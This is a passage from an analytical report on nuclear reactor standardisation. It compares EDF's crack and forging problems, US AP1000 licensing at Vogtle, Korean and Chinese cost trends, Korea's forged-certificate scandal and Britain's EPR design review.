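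By late March 2023, suppliers had delivered 450 pipe elbows and EDF had installed 340 of them. EDF's *Repair of welds with degradation due to stress corrosion* reports 74 weld repairs in 2022 and 228 in 2023. All four N4 reactors were running again by May 2023, and EDF finished replacing the most susceptible pipes in 2024. If the reactors had been of a dozen unrelated designs, EDF would have needed a separate diagnosis and different parts for each. Nobody has measured how much time standardization saved, though, and it also caused a bottleneck because every site needed the same parts and skills at once. EDF brought in Italian forges and North American welders. The workers' combined radiation dose per weld rose by 7% from 2022 to 2023, even though they were repeating similar repairs.

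Cracks have also appeared in replacement pipes. In 2025, EDF inspected welds at Civaux 2 that it had replaced three years earlier and found two cracks up to 2.6 mm deep. One was stress corrosion and the other thermal fatigue, and both had started at tiny welding flaws. EDF now thinks that cracks can begin in less than two years and grow by about 1 mm a year, which is twice the growth rate it had previously estimated and described as conservative. Hot and cold water still formed layers in these pipes, so replacing the metal had left a main source of stress in place. A repair that EDF applies across a series can therefore repeat a mistake in many reactors, as the original design did.

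EDF has added other measures, including grinding the inside of the welds to remove small flaws. It has found almost no stress corrosion in more than 100 welds treated this way on susceptible pipes. The designers of the planned EPR2 reactor can also use what EDF has learned. In 2024 they had not finished designing the piping, and ASN was checking whether they followed WENRA's advice to use fewer welds and avoid layouts in which hot and cold water separate into layers.

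By the end of 2025, EDF had examined more than 1,600 welds and found over 230 stress-corrosion flaws, about 60% of them less than 2 mm deep. ASNR, which counts more than 80 significant cracks, considers the situation under control and planned to rule on EDF's long-term monitoring strategy in 2026. *EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs* (nuclear-news, 2026) reported that in September 2026 EDF extended an outage at Gravelines 5, which belongs to the older 900-megawatt group, by seven weeks to 25 January 2027 after signs of corrosion. Because corrosion takes several forms, this does not yet show that the group is more susceptible to stress corrosion than EDF thought.

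### Carbon in forged parts

An earlier fault had spread through EDF's suppliers. When a large block of steel solidifies, carbon can collect in one region and leave the metal there less tough, an effect called carbon segregation. In April 2015 ASN announced that carbon segregation had affected the top and bottom of the reactor vessel at the unfinished Flamanville 3. ASN told EDF and the manufacturer, Areva, to look for the same problem elsewhere.

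By June 2016, EDF had identified 18 operating reactors with suspect steam generators, the large heat exchangers that cool the main circuit. ASN's *Certain EDF reactor steam generators in service could contain an anomaly* (2016) lists reactors from both the 900-megawatt group and the N4 series. The two groups differ in size and design, but this variety, which limited the stress-corrosion damage, did not prevent the problem here. The suspect parts were the generators' rounded steel bases, and using two suppliers did not help because both Areva's Creusot Forge and Japan Casting and Forging Corporation had made them.

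The Japanese parts were liable to contain the most carbon, and 12 of the 18 reactors had them. EDF had inspected or was inspecting seven of these reactors during scheduled outages. In October 2016 ASN ordered it to inspect the other five within three months, which meant shutting them down (ASN's *Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors*). By mid-January 2017 the regulator had cleared nine of the 12 to restart.

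EDF asked for two more weeks to inspect Tricastin 2 because a cold spell threatened the electricity supply. ASN agreed, judging the delay acceptable for safety (ASN's *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel*). This small concession illustrates Chevet's argument for spare capacity. Without spare capacity, a regulator may have to weigh a safety inspection against a power shortage.

Areva's quality reviews also uncovered irregularities in Creusot Forge's manufacturing files. The reviews covered some 400 heavy components the forge had made since 1965, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Unreliable files are themselves a shared fault, because buyers and regulators in many places use them to decide whether a part needs further testing. EDF's search for repaired welds in 2023 also depended on manufacturers' records from decades earlier. ASNR inspected the EPR2 supply chain in 2025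 and concluded that the industry still fell short of the quality and rigour the project needs.

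## United States: custom-built reactors, then certified designs

American utilities built their first reactors in almost the opposite way from EDF. Dozens of companies ordered plants from four main vendors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox. The vendor supplied the reactor and the equipment that makes steam, and an outside architect-engineer, such as Bechtel or Stone & Webster, usually designed the rest of the plant. Two utilities could therefore buy the same reactor but have different buildings, piping, and control rooms.

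Licensing did little to make the plants more alike. Under the older two-step procedure, utilities built for years before the regulator judged the final design. If safety requirements changed in that time, a utility had to revise its drawings, and sometimes redo finished work, without knowing whether the regulator would accept the result.

### Rising costs within the same design

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) estimated a learning rate of −115% from the overnight costs of 107 American plants (b is about −1.1 in Wright's formula). This means the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, so three doublings raised it about tenfold. They also cite a survey of plants begun after 1970, in which overnight costs overran by an average of 241%.

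An average across a mixed fleet can hide savings within each design, as happened to some extent in France. To check for this, Eash-Gates and colleagues plotted costs separately for the four standard reactor designs that had each passed 8 gigawatts of installed capacity in the United States. They took this threshold from the Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries developing new reactors, whose guidelines assume that costs fall 6% with each doubling of capacity beyond it. Costs rose in all four designs. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

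To find out which costs had grown, they divided the total cost of a plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987, keeping the Westinghouse reactor model the same. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering, administration, supervision and testing, as opposed to the materials, labour and equipment that go into the plant itself. The biggest contributors included design work at the engineers' head offices, supervisors' pay, temporary buildings on the site, and payroll insurance and taxes.

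The figures came from a Department of Energy database, whose compilers offered their own explanations in 1988. They blamed the spread of safety rules and codes, constant redesign in response, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the resulting low morale. These explanations are plausible, but nobody had measured how much each factor contributed. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only some of the rise.

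These results are consistent with the learning that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found when one architect-engineer repeated one model. The four American cost curves each follow a reactor model across different builders, sites and years, so they do not separate the effect of practice from everything else that changed. Suppose practice cuts costs by 8% per doubling, while new rules and falling productivity add 10% a year. A plant started after two doublings and eight years would cost about 80% more than the first one, even though practice had saved 15%. The American data therefore show that sharing a reactor model was not enough to bring costs down when so much of the spending lay outside the reactor, but they do not show that repetition raises costs.

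### How Part 52 settles questions in advance

The NRC introduced design certification and the combined licence in 1989, in Part 52 of its regulations. To have a design certified, a vendor must give the NRC's staff enough detail to reach a final conclusion on every safety question about it. The staff send the vendor questions, draft an evaluation that lists the open issues, take it to the agency's independent advisory committee, and resolve the issues. The NRC then adopts the design as a regulation, in an appendix to Part 52.

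Next, a utility applies for a combined licence, citing the certified design. The NRC reviews the site, the environmental effects, security, and any departures from that design. When several utilities choose the same design, the NRC's policy is "one issue, one review, one position", according to its *New Reactor Licensing Process Lessons Learned Review* (2013). The staff decide each common question once and apply the answer to every application.

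Certification also binds the builder, more tightly for some parts of the design than for others. Tier 1 contains the most important information, and a licensee needs an exemption to depart from it. Any departure from Tier 2*, an intermediate category, requires a licence amendment. A licensee can usually change Tier 2 details without prior approval.

The last step is to show that the finished plant matches the approved design. The licence contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, or ITAAC, most of which come from the design certification. The licensee carries out each item and notifies the NRC when it is complete. NRC staff review all the notices but inspect only a sample of the work. The licensee may load fuel only after the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria.

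### Reviewing the AP1000

Westinghouse's AP1000 is the only design that American companies have built under these rules. It is an enlarged version of the AP600, which the NRC certified in 1999. Both use gravity and other natural forces instead of powered pumps to cool the reactor in an accident. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*, a staff report from 2016, gives the review times for the designs certified by then. Each total covers the time from application to certification, and the stages of a review could overlap.

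| Design | Certified | Safety review (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1997 | 61 | 98 |
| System 80+ | 1997 | 39 | 98 |
| AP600 | 1999 | 69 | 90 |
| AP1000 | 2006 | 27 | 46 |
| AP1000, amended | 2011 | 43 | 55 |
| ESBWR | 2014 | 63 | 109 |

The AP1000's first review took about half as long as the AP600's, and it seems clear that the NRC saved years by using the AP600 as a reference design and reusing its review. Before Westinghouse applied, the staff spent several months working out which of their AP600 conclusions still held for the larger reactor and which needed more work. The NRC also assigned some of the same reviewers. General experience with Part 52 does not explain the saving, because the review of the later ESBWR, a new General Electric design with passive safety features, took longer than any other.

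Some of that time was lost again when Westinghouse amended the design. It told the NRC about its plans at about the time of the 2006 certification, because it had found things to change during detailed engineering and wanted approval for sites with softer soil. The amendment later had to cover a new requirement on aircraft impacts too. China was already building AP1000s, and problems found there led to further changes during the NRC's review. The original certification and the amendment together took 101 months, longer than the AP600 had needed.

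These calendar times are a poor measure of staff effort. The NRC put off accepting the amendment until it had revised Part 52, and it was reviewing several licence applications at the same time. Still, the NRC's 2013 review found that late design changes had forced staff to repeat work on several applications. Applicants and staff agreed that a vendor should freeze the design, ideally before submitting it.

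### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

In early 2012 the NRC issued combined licences for four AP1000s, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. All four had the same certified design and licensing process. The owners of V.C. Summer stopped construction in July 2017 after spending $9 billion, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. Vogtle 3 began commercial operation in July 2023, more than eleven years after it was licensed, and Vogtle 4 followed in 2024. In 2020 Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that the Vogtle project would cost $25 billion, or $11,000 per kilowatt, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion, and they expected the cost to rise further.

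Certification had settled whether the design was safe enough, but not whether it was ready to build. By August 2023 the NRC had approved 195 requests to amend the Vogtle licences, and 104 of them included an exemption from Tier 1. These figures come from the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), which covers both projects.

There were probably two reasons for so many amendments. Westinghouse had its design certified before finishing it, so the builders kept finding things to change. The certification also locked in too much detail. Industry representatives argued this in 2013, and the NRC saw merit in the argument. For example, the certified documents specified how to weld certain modules together, when only the strength of the weld mattered for safety. Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle, even needed amendments to edit a bibliography, because the whole document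 containing it was in Tier 2*. The NRC now says that it would put less in that category.

The acceptance criteria caused similar trouble. One required a coating with a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. When a batch measured 99.88, Southern Nuclear had to write a report justifying its use, and the NRC had to review it. Another criterion specified nitrogen for a test in which compressed air would have worked equally well, and the company needed an amendment and an exemption to use air.

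Other criteria were too vague. Several tests had to take place under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but nobody had defined the term. For one set of valves, a literal reading would have required violently depressurizing the reactor's cooling system into the containment building. Southern Nuclear also thought it could meet a criterion on access control by inspecting the layout of the barriers, but the NRC had meant the company to show that the barriers worked. An on-site inspection revealed this disagreement, which the paperwork had not shown, and the company eventually tested the barriers.

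On average, the NRC took 164 days to review a Vogtle amendment in 2013 and 250 days in 2016. In 2017 its managers set a target of finishing 90% of reviews within 180 days, and reviews became faster. Over the whole project, 63% took less than 180 days. The agency concluded that it had not unnecessarily delayed construction and had usually approved amendments by the date the company requested. This is the NRC's judgement of its own work, though in 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, had reached a similar conclusion about the earlier licensing stage. Part 52 did achieve one of its aims, which was to avoid leaving a finished plant idle while its owner waited for permission to run it, as could happen under the old procedure. At Vogtle, the NRC gave permission about a week after the company reported each unit complete.

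### What the second unit saved the regulator

Vogtle also shows how much work a regulator saves when a builder repeats a design, which the French cost studies do not measure. The NRC had estimated that each unit would need 15,000 hours of direct inspection for the ITAAC and 10,000 for the company's programmes, such as quality assurance. The actual hours below are calculated from the percentages the NRC reports.

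| | Estimate per unit | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITAAC inspection | 15,000 | 19,350 | 10,200 |
| Programme inspection | 10,000 | 12,200 | 7,000 |
| Total | 25,000 | 31,550 | 17,200 |

Vogtle 4 needed 45% fewer inspection hours than Vogtle 3. The NRC attributes most of the drop to experience, which let inspectors concentrate on what mattered, and adds that the builders had to redo less work. That saving is much larger than the 8% or so per doubling of experience estimated for construction costs in France and the United States. But conditions were about as favourable as they could be, with the same site, the same company and many of the same inspectors. An AP1000 built in another state by a new builder would probably save less.

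Direct inspection was also a small part of the NRC's work, taking about 49,000 hours for the two units together, out of roughly 320,000 hours that the agency billed to the company. Much of the rest went on licensing, travel, preparation and project management. The company's schedule kept slipping, so inspectors repeatedly prepared for work that was not ready to inspect. The NRC had chosen many inspection items in advance and found that its staff were "chasing" them around the site. It now recommends that inspectors sample whatever safety-related work is under way.

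Even a large cut in these hours would barely change the price of a plant. If the NRC charged $300 an hour, 320,000 hours would cost $96 million, or about 0.4% of the $25 billion estimate for Vogtle. A utility also pays its own staff and contractors to prepare applications, and a delay can cost far more than the fees. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that labour productivity at recent plants was up to thirteen times lower than the industry had expected, a problem that licensing reform would not fix.

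The NRC has had little chance to see how much certification saves when a design is used at many sites. By September 2009, companies had applied to build 28 reactors at 18 sites. The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* lists current licences for eight units, of which only the two at Vogtle have been built.

### The 2026 update

Westinghouse now wants later plants to copy Vogtle as it was built. On 6 April 2026, Westinghouse (2026) announced that it had sent the NRC a revised version of the document that defines the AP1000, with Vogtle 4 as the reference plant, and had asked for approval within the year. The NRC said the revision could provide "a validated baseline" for repeat licensing, according to POWER Magazine, a trade publication.

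The AP1000's certification was due to expire in February 2046, and a vendor can normally apply for renewal only between 36 and 12 months before expiry (Dalton, *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification*, 2026). Westinghouse was applying almost 17 years early, so it needed an exemption, which the NRC granted in July. On 14 October the NRC announced that it had approved the new version and extended the certification to 2066 (Newsroom America, *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066*, 2026).

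On 4 December the NRC withdrew the renewal after receiving an adverse comment on a companion proposal, according to EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* (2026). The NRC appears to have used a fast procedure called a direct final rule, which takes effect automatically unless someone submits a significant objection. It had used the same procedure in 2025 to lengthen certifications to 40 years. For now, the certified AP1000 is still the 2011 version, without the changes made at Vogtle. The withdrawal does not mean the NRC has found anything wrong with the design.

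The case for the update is strong but limited. The NRC has already reviewed nearly 200 amendments for Vogtle, and without an updated certification the next applicant would have to seek approval for many of the same changes. Reviewing the same weld or valve again would take up staff time and probably find little. The updated design would also be more complete than the one the NRC certified in 2011, since two plants have been built to it. The NRC would still review each new site and its security arrangements.

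A faster review may also be less thorough. The NRC approved the update in six months, while the safety review of the previous amendment took 43 months. Part of the difference is justified, because the staff had already examined most of the changes individually. But they did so over a decade, each time for one project, so someone still has to check that the changes work together and that none of them suits only the Vogtle site.

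A few years of operation at two plants also cannot reveal faults that develop slowly. EDF found the cracks at Civaux 1 more than twenty years after building its N4 reactors. If the AP1000 has a similar weakness, many plants could be built with it before anyone notices, because the design's certification lasts until 2066. The NRC could still order changes to protect the public, but by then all of those plants would need them.

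Earlier reviews suggest that saving time at the wrong stage can cause delays later. The NRC accepted some of the first combined licence applications despite numerous deficiencies, so that its staff could start work, and later concluded that this had prolonged the reviews. Slow scrutiny has also caught real problems. In 2013, after more than five years of reviewing the American version of the EPR, a design that British regulators also examined, the NRC told its vendor, Areva, that the company had not shown the digital control systems to be sufficiently independent of one another. A deadline would have put pressure on the staff to accept weaker evidence. Areva suspended its application in 2015.

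The NRC is also extending reuse to newer kinds of reactor. Part 53, its newest set of licensing rules, is open to any reactor technology and relies more on analysing a plant's risks than on detailed requirements written for large water-cooled reactors. The NRC's October 2026 rule on reusing Energy and War Department authorisations amended both Part 53 and the older two-step rules. This rule depends more heavily on the earlier approval than the AP1000 update does, because the NRC would be relying on another department's judgement of a demonstration reactor, which may be smaller, run for less time and serve a different purpose, rather than on its own reviews of two full-size commercial plants.

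## South Korea and China: reactor series that kept costs down

South Korea and China seem to have avoided the rising costs of the French and American programmes. The best-known evidence on South Korea is a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all the reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute, the American think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, summarised the study in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. It reported that costs fell continuously in South Korea, while American costs soared for plants under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

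According to the study, South Korean reactor costs fell by 50% between the first reactor, dated to 1971, and the most recent ones, which cost around $2,000 per kilowatt. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues report these figures in a critique, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They point out that reactors begun around the world in the 1970s typically cost $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, so South Korea started from a high price and came down to a typical one.

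Halving the cost over about 26 reactors implies a learning rate of roughly 14% per doubling of the number built. At the 8% or so implied by the French and American data, costs would have fallen by only a third, and only if South Korea had built one design throughout, which it did not. Either something besides practice was lowering Korean costs or the figures are wrong.

### Unaudited figures

The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that the figures had not been independently audited and that Lovering and her co-authors had not released them. South Korea was also the only one of the seven countries where the critics saw costs falling in the modern era, so the study's most hopeful finding depended on the data that were hardest to check. Gilbert and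 colleagues noticed that the study gave the number of Korean reactors as anywhere from 24 to 28, although only 24 existed in 2014. They suspected that the utility had supplied estimates for unfinished plants.

The Breakthrough Institute has since put the data online. Other researchers can now check the calculations, but they still cannot check the utility's accounts.

Both groups of critics also objected to leaving out interest. Lovering replied, in an interview with Reimers (2016), *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, that financing differs so much between countries that including it would hide the trends she was looking for. Overnight cost is the right measure for testing whether repetition makes reactors cheaper to build, though not for deciding whether to buy one. Korean building times also stayed fairly short and stable, so adding interest would probably not turn the fall in costs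 into a rise. The lack of an audit is a more serious problem, so although Korean costs probably fell, the 50% figure deserves little weight.

### One utility and one design line

South Korea skipped small demonstration plants and began by importing large foreign reactors. It then built Yonggwang 3 and 4 under a technology-transfer programme with the American vendor Combustion Engineering. Margolis, who helped to start up both reactors, recalls the programme in *A Study in Nuclear Success* (2011). Korean engineers used that design to develop the OPR1000, which became the country's standard plant, and later the larger APR1400.

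The state-owned company Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power owns and runs all of South Korea's reactors and manages their construction. A sister company, KEPCO E&C, does the engineering. The same engineers therefore repeated the same model, the only kind of experience that clearly lowered costs in Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's data. But the Breakthrough Institute also lists several reactors per site, stable regulation, economic growth and manufacturing ability as possible causes, and Lovering and her co-authors did not separate their effects.

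They also did not measure the regulator's work. South Korea still reviews its standard design. When four APR1400s were already running, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC), the national regulator, considered another unit of the same type only after a full safety review and ten rounds of discussion by its expert advisers.

### From four suppliers to two domestic models

China began with a much wider variety of reactors. By 2000 it had completed three and was building eight more, from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, attributed the variety partly to financing constraints. He thought it could still prove to be "optimal experimentation" if China learned systematically from the different reactors and later settled on one design. He suggested that China might need to run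 the new plants before choosing.

China narrowed its choice of designs as it expanded rapidly from 2005 to 2010, building about 30 reactors of two domestic models, the CNP and the CPR. But both drew on French technology, and China had begun developing its own French-based design while still importing reactors from elsewhere. Its early mix of reactors was therefore only partly a comparison of designs.

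The narrowing was also temporary. China was already building American AP1000s and French EPRs when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. It then sped up its move to safer designs and developed a new model of its own, the HPR. The first units of these designs cost more and took longer. The two EPRs at Taishan cost about 85 billion yuan, compared with an original budget of about 50 billion, according to Liu's talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. (The transcript gives both sums in dollars, which must be a slip.)

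Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since. In a talk, Liu put current costs at $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt. Chinese builders usually take five or six years to complete a reactor, roughly half as long as French and American builders.

These figures are unaudited too. Liu gathered total investment costs from news reports, statistical yearbooks and environmental assessments, then removed the interest by assuming a rate of 3.5%, typical of what state-owned nuclear companies pay. If a company spends evenly over six years and the total with interest comes to 100, the overnight cost is about 90 at 3.5% interest and about 81 at 7%. An error of that size would not produce a halving of costs. Inaccurate or incomplete investment totals could distort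 the figures more, and outsiders have no good way to find them.

### How much of the saving came from standard designs

The timing is evidence against standard designs having caused most of the fall in costs. If costs had halved by the early 2000s, most of the fall came while China was still buying reactors from several countries, before it began its large domestic series in 2005. The series may then have helped keep costs level. However, Liu and colleagues describe costs as declining since 2000 in a web summary of the article. If so, the standard models would account for more of the fall.

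Liu attributes the savings mainly to Chinese companies replacing foreign ones. Plants with a higher share of domestic contracts cost less per kilowatt, and some Chinese parts, such as charging pumps and ring cranes, cost half as much as imports. This is partly persuasive, but the domestic share grew along with experience, so the correlation does not show how much each lowered costs. Half-price parts also cannot explain the whole fall. If every Chinese substitute cost half as much as the import, a country would have to replace the entire plant to halve its cost. Until 2005, Chinese suppliers mostly made the simpler components, although Chinese firms also did the construction work. Either cheap labour must have saved well over half, or other savings must have contributed.

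Liu also looked for learning directly and found little. The CNP model's learning rate was not statistically significant. Costs fell with experience for the more standardised CPR, but its builders were also buying more domestic parts and putting more reactors on each site, first two, then four, then six. The second reactor of a pair took about as long to build as the first.

Liu's results on construction time are more informative. Firms became faster at putting up the buildings, which are much the same at every plant, but slower at installing equipment, which varies between models and has become more complicated. This fits the idea that people learn mainly by repeating the same task, and it is the best evidence in the Chinese data that standardisation helps. However, it concerns time, not cost, and Liu found only a limited effect overall.

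A Chinese-designed HPR costs about $2,000 per kilowatt in China and roughly twice that in Pakistan. The design is the same, so much of the low Chinese price must depend on Chinese suppliers, labour and institutions, although some of the difference may come from shipping and from working in a new country.

Overnight cost excludes interest, so cheap state loans cannot have lowered it directly, but they could have lowered it indirectly by paying for a steady flow of orders. Standard designs probably had an indirect effect too, because a manufacturer has much more reason to invest in making a pump if 30 reactors will use it than if only two will. Some of the saving that Liu credits to domestic suppliers may therefore depend on standardisation, but nobody has measured how much.

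### Forged test reports in South Korea

Buying from domestic suppliers also exposed South Korea to a large fraud. In November 2012, the government announced that eight suppliers had apparently forged about 60 quality certificates covering 7,682 parts delivered since 2003, according to World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*. An outside tip had alerted KHNP that September, according to WISE International (2019), an anti-nuclear group. Most of the parts were items such as fuses, switches and cooling fans, and officials said they were not critical to safety.

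A second case, in May 2013, was more serious. It involved control cable that has to keep carrying safety signals during an accident. Together, the two cases affected these reactors:

| Reactors | Suspect parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanbit 5 and 6 | Fuses, switches and similar parts | Shut down for replacement |
| Hanbit 3 and 4, Hanul 3 | Similar parts | Kept running during replacement |
| Shin Kori 2, Shin Wolsong 1 | Control cable | Ordered to shut down |
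| Shin Kori 1 | Control cable | Already shut for maintenance; not allowed to restart |
| Shin Wolsong 2 | Control cable | Newly built; not allowed to start |
| Shin Kori 3 and 4 | Control cable | Under construction; delayed by about a year |

Philip Andrews-Speed, an academic at the National University of Singapore, gives the fullest account of the cable fraud. *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea’s nuclear mafia* (2020), from the anti-nuclear publication Nuclear Monitor, quotes him at length. In 2004, KHNP decided to buy this cable from a domestic supplier for the first time. It chose JS Cable, which could not make cable to the required standard. JS Cable hired a Korean testing firm, Saehan TEP, which could not carry out the accident test and passed the work to a Canadian laboratory.

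The laboratory tested six samples, and five failed. JS Cable sent six more, of which two passed, but only because nobody had first exposed them to the radiation the test required. So only one of the twelve samples had properly passed. KHNP then told KEPCO E&C to make the results acceptable, and KEPCO E&C, Saehan TEP and JS Cable agreed to rewrite the report to show that every sample had passed. Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling* (2013) also cites the regulator as saying that the cable had failed nine of 12 tests.

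The laboratory's test found the fault, but the companies that received the report hid it from the regulator. Better tests would not have prevented this, but the regulator might have caught the fraud if the laboratory had sent it the results directly.

An anonymous tip exposed the fraud in April 2013, according to The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013). The regulator had been investigating fake test reports since the start of the year, but the reactors had passed their ordinary checks with the cable installed. The NSSC said the cable posed no immediate threat to the public, according to Yonhap News' *S. Korea suspends operation of four nuclear reactors due to fake parts* (2013).

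With the shutdowns, ten of the country's 23 reactors were offline, some for unrelated reasons. The government expected about 77,000 megawatts of generating capacity that summer and peak demand of 79,000. KHNP was to replace the cable in about four months. But the three completed reactors that the regulator had stopped in May were still offline in October, when the government announced 100 indictments (SEJ's *South Korea Charges 100 With Corruption Over Nuclear Scandal*). Those indicted included a former KHNP chief executive. The scandal makes the lack of an independent audit of KHNP's cost figures harder to excuse, though it does not show that the figures are false.

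Investigators went on to check about 295,000 quality documents. They found 2,225 forgeries, under 1% of the total, but could not verify another 60,832, according to *Nuclear Procurement System*, a Seoul National University thesis (Kim, 2015). The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the regulator's technical body, lists 2,114 forged test reports and only 3,408 that were unclear or unverifiable. The unverified number may be lower because investigators traced many of the missing originals between the two counts.

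### Why the cable reached six reactors

The fraud had little to do with reactor design, since the bad cable went into two APR1400s (Shin Kori 3 and 4) and four OPR1000s. Changing the design gave no protection because one company bought for the whole fleet, and its decision to accept the cable affected all six reactors. French reactors of different series had also shared suspect forged parts.

KHNP also had to police its own suppliers. According to Andrews-Speed, the nuclear safety law set no standards for parts until 2014, so selling substandard parts before then did not violate it. KHNP had too much influence over KEPCO E&C for that company to act as a second check. In 2013, The New York Times cited critics who said the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety got 60% of its budget from KHNP.

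A shortage of testers was only part of the problem. Kim found only one domestic certifier for commercial parts adapted to nuclear use, which caused delays that encouraged suppliers to cheat. But as many as 2,500 firms could issue ordinary quality documents, and they competed so fiercely for work that suppliers, who could take their business elsewhere, could put pressure on them. Kim therefore recommended more certifiers for the adapted parts and fewer firms, under stricter standards, for the quality documents.

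A later government audit found that six certifiers had skipped required repeat tests and made up results, even though the state had designated them, according to Eco-Business' *Audit finds fake certificates for parts in nuclear plants*. South Korea has since given the regulator more power over suppliers. But in October 2025, KHNP's own audit data showed that 718 bearings delivered to four of its plants were counterfeit, many of them in the grade most important for safety (Asia Business Daily's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit*).

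## Britain: reviewing a reactor that other countries had reviewed

When EDF and Areva asked British regulators to assess the EPR, two were already under construction, one in Finland and the other, Flamanville 3, in France. The British regulators still examined the design themselves, from 2008 to 2012. EDF changed the design before and during the construction of two reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. Its figures for those changes are now the main evidence in an argument over whether the British review was worth the cost.

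### A law that sets the goal

British law sets a general duty to reduce risk and does not specify how many pumps or control systems a reactor needs. The Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The nuclear industry calls this reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A company must make a safety improvement unless the money, time and effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Act does not define gross disproportion. If a modification costs £10 million and the reduction in risk is valued at £4 million, the company can argue that it need not go ahead, but the regulator may disagree.

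The company makes that argument in a safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge it against the agency's Safety Assessment Principles. The principles are meant for inspectors. But designers often use them as a guide to what a safety case should contain, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce that the prime minister set up to propose reforms.

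In a Generic Design Assessment (GDA), ONR and the environmental regulators review a reactor design before anyone has committed to a site. The assessment is voluntary, and a company that completes it still needs a site licence, environmental permits and planning permission. For the EPR, inspectors examined the claims in the safety case, then the arguments for them, then the evidence. They listed the issues that EDF and Areva had to resolve before nuclear construction could start, and the companies did so in a close-out phase. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) explains that inspectors assess a targeted sample of a safety case because assessing all of it is seldom possible or necessary.

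### The dispute over 7,000 design changes

In January 2024, EDF's subsidiary NNB GenCo announced higher costs and further delays at Hinkley Point C. The company said in its newsletter that it had adapted the design to meet British regulations, making 7,000 changes and adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Journalists began to blame ONR for the changes, costs and delays. After an article in The Times, ONR (2024) replied that most of the changes had a range of causes, including the Fukushima accident, international standards, experience at other EPRs and EDF's own choices. A month later, ONR published a study of its influence on the design.

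ONR (2024) could not identify the 7,000 changes in detail. It believes that about 5,000 date from the basic design work of 2014–2018 and 2,000 from the detailed design stage in 2019. EDF classed only 7% of the 2,000, or about 140, as having a significant effect on safety, cost or schedule, and some of those will have had nothing to do with nuclear safety. Nobody has produced a breakdown of the earlier 5,000, so ONR's expectation that few of them concerned nuclear safety is an extrapolation.

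ONR also counted 82 changes that EDF and Areva proposed during the GDA and before site licensing. Although the companies proposed all of them, 54 were part of their responses to issues that the regulators had raised. The 82 changes came before the 7,000, and a single one could have led to hundreds of later revisions to drawings and specifications, so dividing 82 by 7,000 (about 1%) doesn't give the share of changes that the regulator caused.

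The claim about concrete is easier to test. NNB GenCo told ONR that the main civil works, excluding marine works, need about 21% more concrete than it had estimated in 2010. ONR estimates that the changes agreed during the GDA added less than 5%, or at most about a quarter of the increase. It thinks much of the rest came from ground conditions, extra buildings for the site, and improvements that EDF chose to make. But ONR could not tell which kinds of steel EDF had counted, or whether EDF had compared the same set of buildings at Hinkley Point C and Flamanville 3.

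Neither side has established the total cost of the regulator's requirements, and the amount of concrete added is a poor guide to it. Extra floors in two of the buildings that house safety equipment added less than 2% to the concrete, but ONR accepts that redesigning those buildings took considerable effort. It also accepts that the changes agreed during the GDA were harder to carry out than EDF and Areva had estimated.

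ONR points out that the companies never argued that any change was grossly disproportionate, even as the costs became clearer. This is weak evidence that the changes were worth making. Fingleton found that much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to challenge expensive requirements. A developer that disputes a requirement also risks delaying its own approval.

There were good reasons for some of the changes. EDF and Areva had proposed to insulate the main reactor components with fibrous material. If a pipe burst, loose fibres could clog the filters on the emergency cooling system or reach the fuel. Other modern designs had moved away from fibre, and Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating reactor, mostly used metal foil. NNB GenCo eventually replaced almost all the fibre with metal insulation. The metal took up more room, and the company had to test pumps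 again because the data from Flamanville 3 no longer applied. It submitted the change in 2020, seven years after the GDA close-out, and ONR could not find out why it had taken so long. The French EPR2 design now uses metal insulation too.

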